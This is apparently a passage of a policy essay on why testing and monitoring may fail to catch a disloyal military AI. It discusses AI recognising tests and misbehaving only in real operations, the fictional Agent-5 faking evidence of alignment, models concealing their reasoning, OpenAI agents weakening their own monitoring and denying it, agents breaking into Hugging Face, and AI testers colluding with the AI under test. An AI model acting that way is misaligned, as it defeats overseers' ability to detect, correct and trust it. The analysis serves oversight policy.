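This kind of testing works well for accidental failures. A drone that failed on 1% of its missions would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. So a drone that completes all 300 probably has a failure rate below 1%, as long as the trials resemble real missions. Engineers can add jamming, bad weather and decoys to make the trials more realistic.

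The calculation assumes that the drone behaves the same way in a trial as it does in war. A machine that can recognise a test could pass any number of them. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's software followed fixed rules, while a capable AI could use anything it knew about the world to judge whether a situation was real. Testers could still catch a disloyal AI if it sometimes mistook a test for a real operation. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it believes an operation is real, and makes this mistake in one test in 1,000. Testers who ran 3,000 trials would have about a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

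But an AI as patient as Agent-5 could wait for something that no tester can stage, such as a war that has gone on for months and that all its sources of information confirm. Thorough tests would still be worthwhile, because they would force the AI to behave well for longer and pass up opportunities to betray its operators, but they couldn't show that it would never take one.

Testers could also try to examine an AI's internal workings instead of its behaviour. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, these methods aren't yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. In AI 2027, the committee believes it has such evidence, but Agent-5 faked it.

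Testing also has to keep up with updates. A tank may stay largely the same for ten years after its trials, but the White House wants the armed forces to adopt new AI models without delay. Each new model would need its own evidence, even when it is used in planning software, which doesn't need the senior review in Directive 3000.09 because it isn't a weapon.

### A smaller testing office

The American testing office has been shrinking, and would find it hard to keep up with new AI models even if it were growing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%. According to the letter from Warren's office, which quotes Congress's auditors, the testing office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Over the same period, the number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes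 per post to nearly six. The two-thirds cut that Liang reports in the Pentagon's 2026 budget request may partly be the same reduction.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff also lost access to the office's central store of test data for about two months because the nonprofit that ran it had lost its contract.

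New autonomous systems are among those the office is most likely to miss. Many new weapons use a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The auditors also worried that the armed services might be using the faster route to avoid operational testing.

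The Pentagon argues that the cuts save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Hegseth's order put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, the Democrats who signed the letter, say the Pentagon has provided no analysis to justify the decision and complain that it has removed the office's public annual reports from its website. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, has argued that those reports matter because the press and Congress pay attention to them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he adds that the need for expert testers will grow as weapons use more AI.

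More testers wouldn't solve the problem of an AI that behaves well only during tests, but they would be more likely to catch an unreliable one and to notice small oddities that a busy official would dismiss. The cuts may also encourage the office to rely on AI. Warren and Norcross ask Hegseth how the office will measure its own performance, including on staff duties that AI may supplement. If an AI that helped with testing came from the same developer as the AI under test, the two might share goals, as Agent-4 and Agent-5 do.

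### Monitoring today's models

A military could also monitor an AI after deploying it. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests this way, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Recent evidence suggests such monitoring is getting harder for AI.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what they reveal in their written reasoning when researchers ask them to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

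This matters for laws such as the Senate's draft, which would require the Pentagon to record the logic behind an AI's choice of targets. Investigators could learn little from that record if the model did its real reasoning elsewhere. But the models were following instructions when they controlled their reasoning, and their ability to do so isn't evidence that they have anything to hide. The risk would also be small for an army that used such a model to schedule supply trucks.

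Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed in an October review, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

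METR wasn't assessing military use, and it didn't conclude that Anthropic's models are disloyal. Its reasoning is somewhat reassuring about the AI that armed forces have now, but much less so about a handover, because generals would want to put an AI in command only once it was far more capable, and by then the reasoning would no longer apply.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents it was using itself treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that the agents may simply have been too persistent in trying to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

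The agents don't seem to have been pursuing a larger plan, and OpenAI did find out. But an army could lose its monitoring in the same way without any AI being disloyal. A logistics agent ordered to clear a backlog might switch off a safeguard that was slowing it down. The obvious precaution is to run monitoring on systems the agents can't change, which is harder on a network designed to connect everything.

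Developers may also be less able to discover such behaviour in military use. OpenAI found these cases by monitoring its own agents, but once a model runs on classified networks, the armed forces may have to do most of the monitoring, with fewer people who understand how the model normally behaves.

### Would visible failures slow adoption?

An optimist could reply that armies don't need perfect checks, because AI systems will fail in obvious ways before anyone puts them in charge of a war, and officers who have seen the failures will refuse to give AI more control. Horowitz and Kahn cite psychological research that offers some support for this, showing that people distrust an automated system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable.

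The Patriot's history suggests that armed forces respond to accidents by fixing the weapon. The US Army kept the missile in service after its accidents in 2003 and worked on its software and training, and many countries still want to buy it. This was probably the right decision, since the Patriot has stopped real missiles. An accident is more likely to end a programme if the weapon isn't much use or if commanders have a good alternative. Officials can also blame people instead of the machine, as they mostly have for the strike on the school in Minab.

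In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

There is no public sign that this or the year's other incidents have reduced military demand. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, two months after the break-in, and his officials set deadlines for it in November, after OpenAI had described how its agents weakened their monitoring. These announcements are about drones more than language models, but the Pentagon also hasn't publicly dropped OpenAI as a supplier for its classified networks. Some officers may have been impressed by the break-in, since armed forces want AI that can attack computer networks.

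It may be too early to judge. Military budgets and contracts take a year or more to change, and Congress hasn't finished the defence bill that would create a register of AI failures and near misses. None of the incidents killed anyone, and none is known to have involved a weapon. An AI that attacked its own side's troops would probably have a much greater effect, at least on the kind of system involved.

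The optimist's argument is strongest for unreliable AI, because its faults will show. A disloyal AI would try to avoid any failure that people could trace to it. An earlier model that was disloyal but less careful might still give armies a warning, if they took its behavior as evidence about later models too. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Oversight Committee gets a warning like this about Agent-4 and votes to keep using it.
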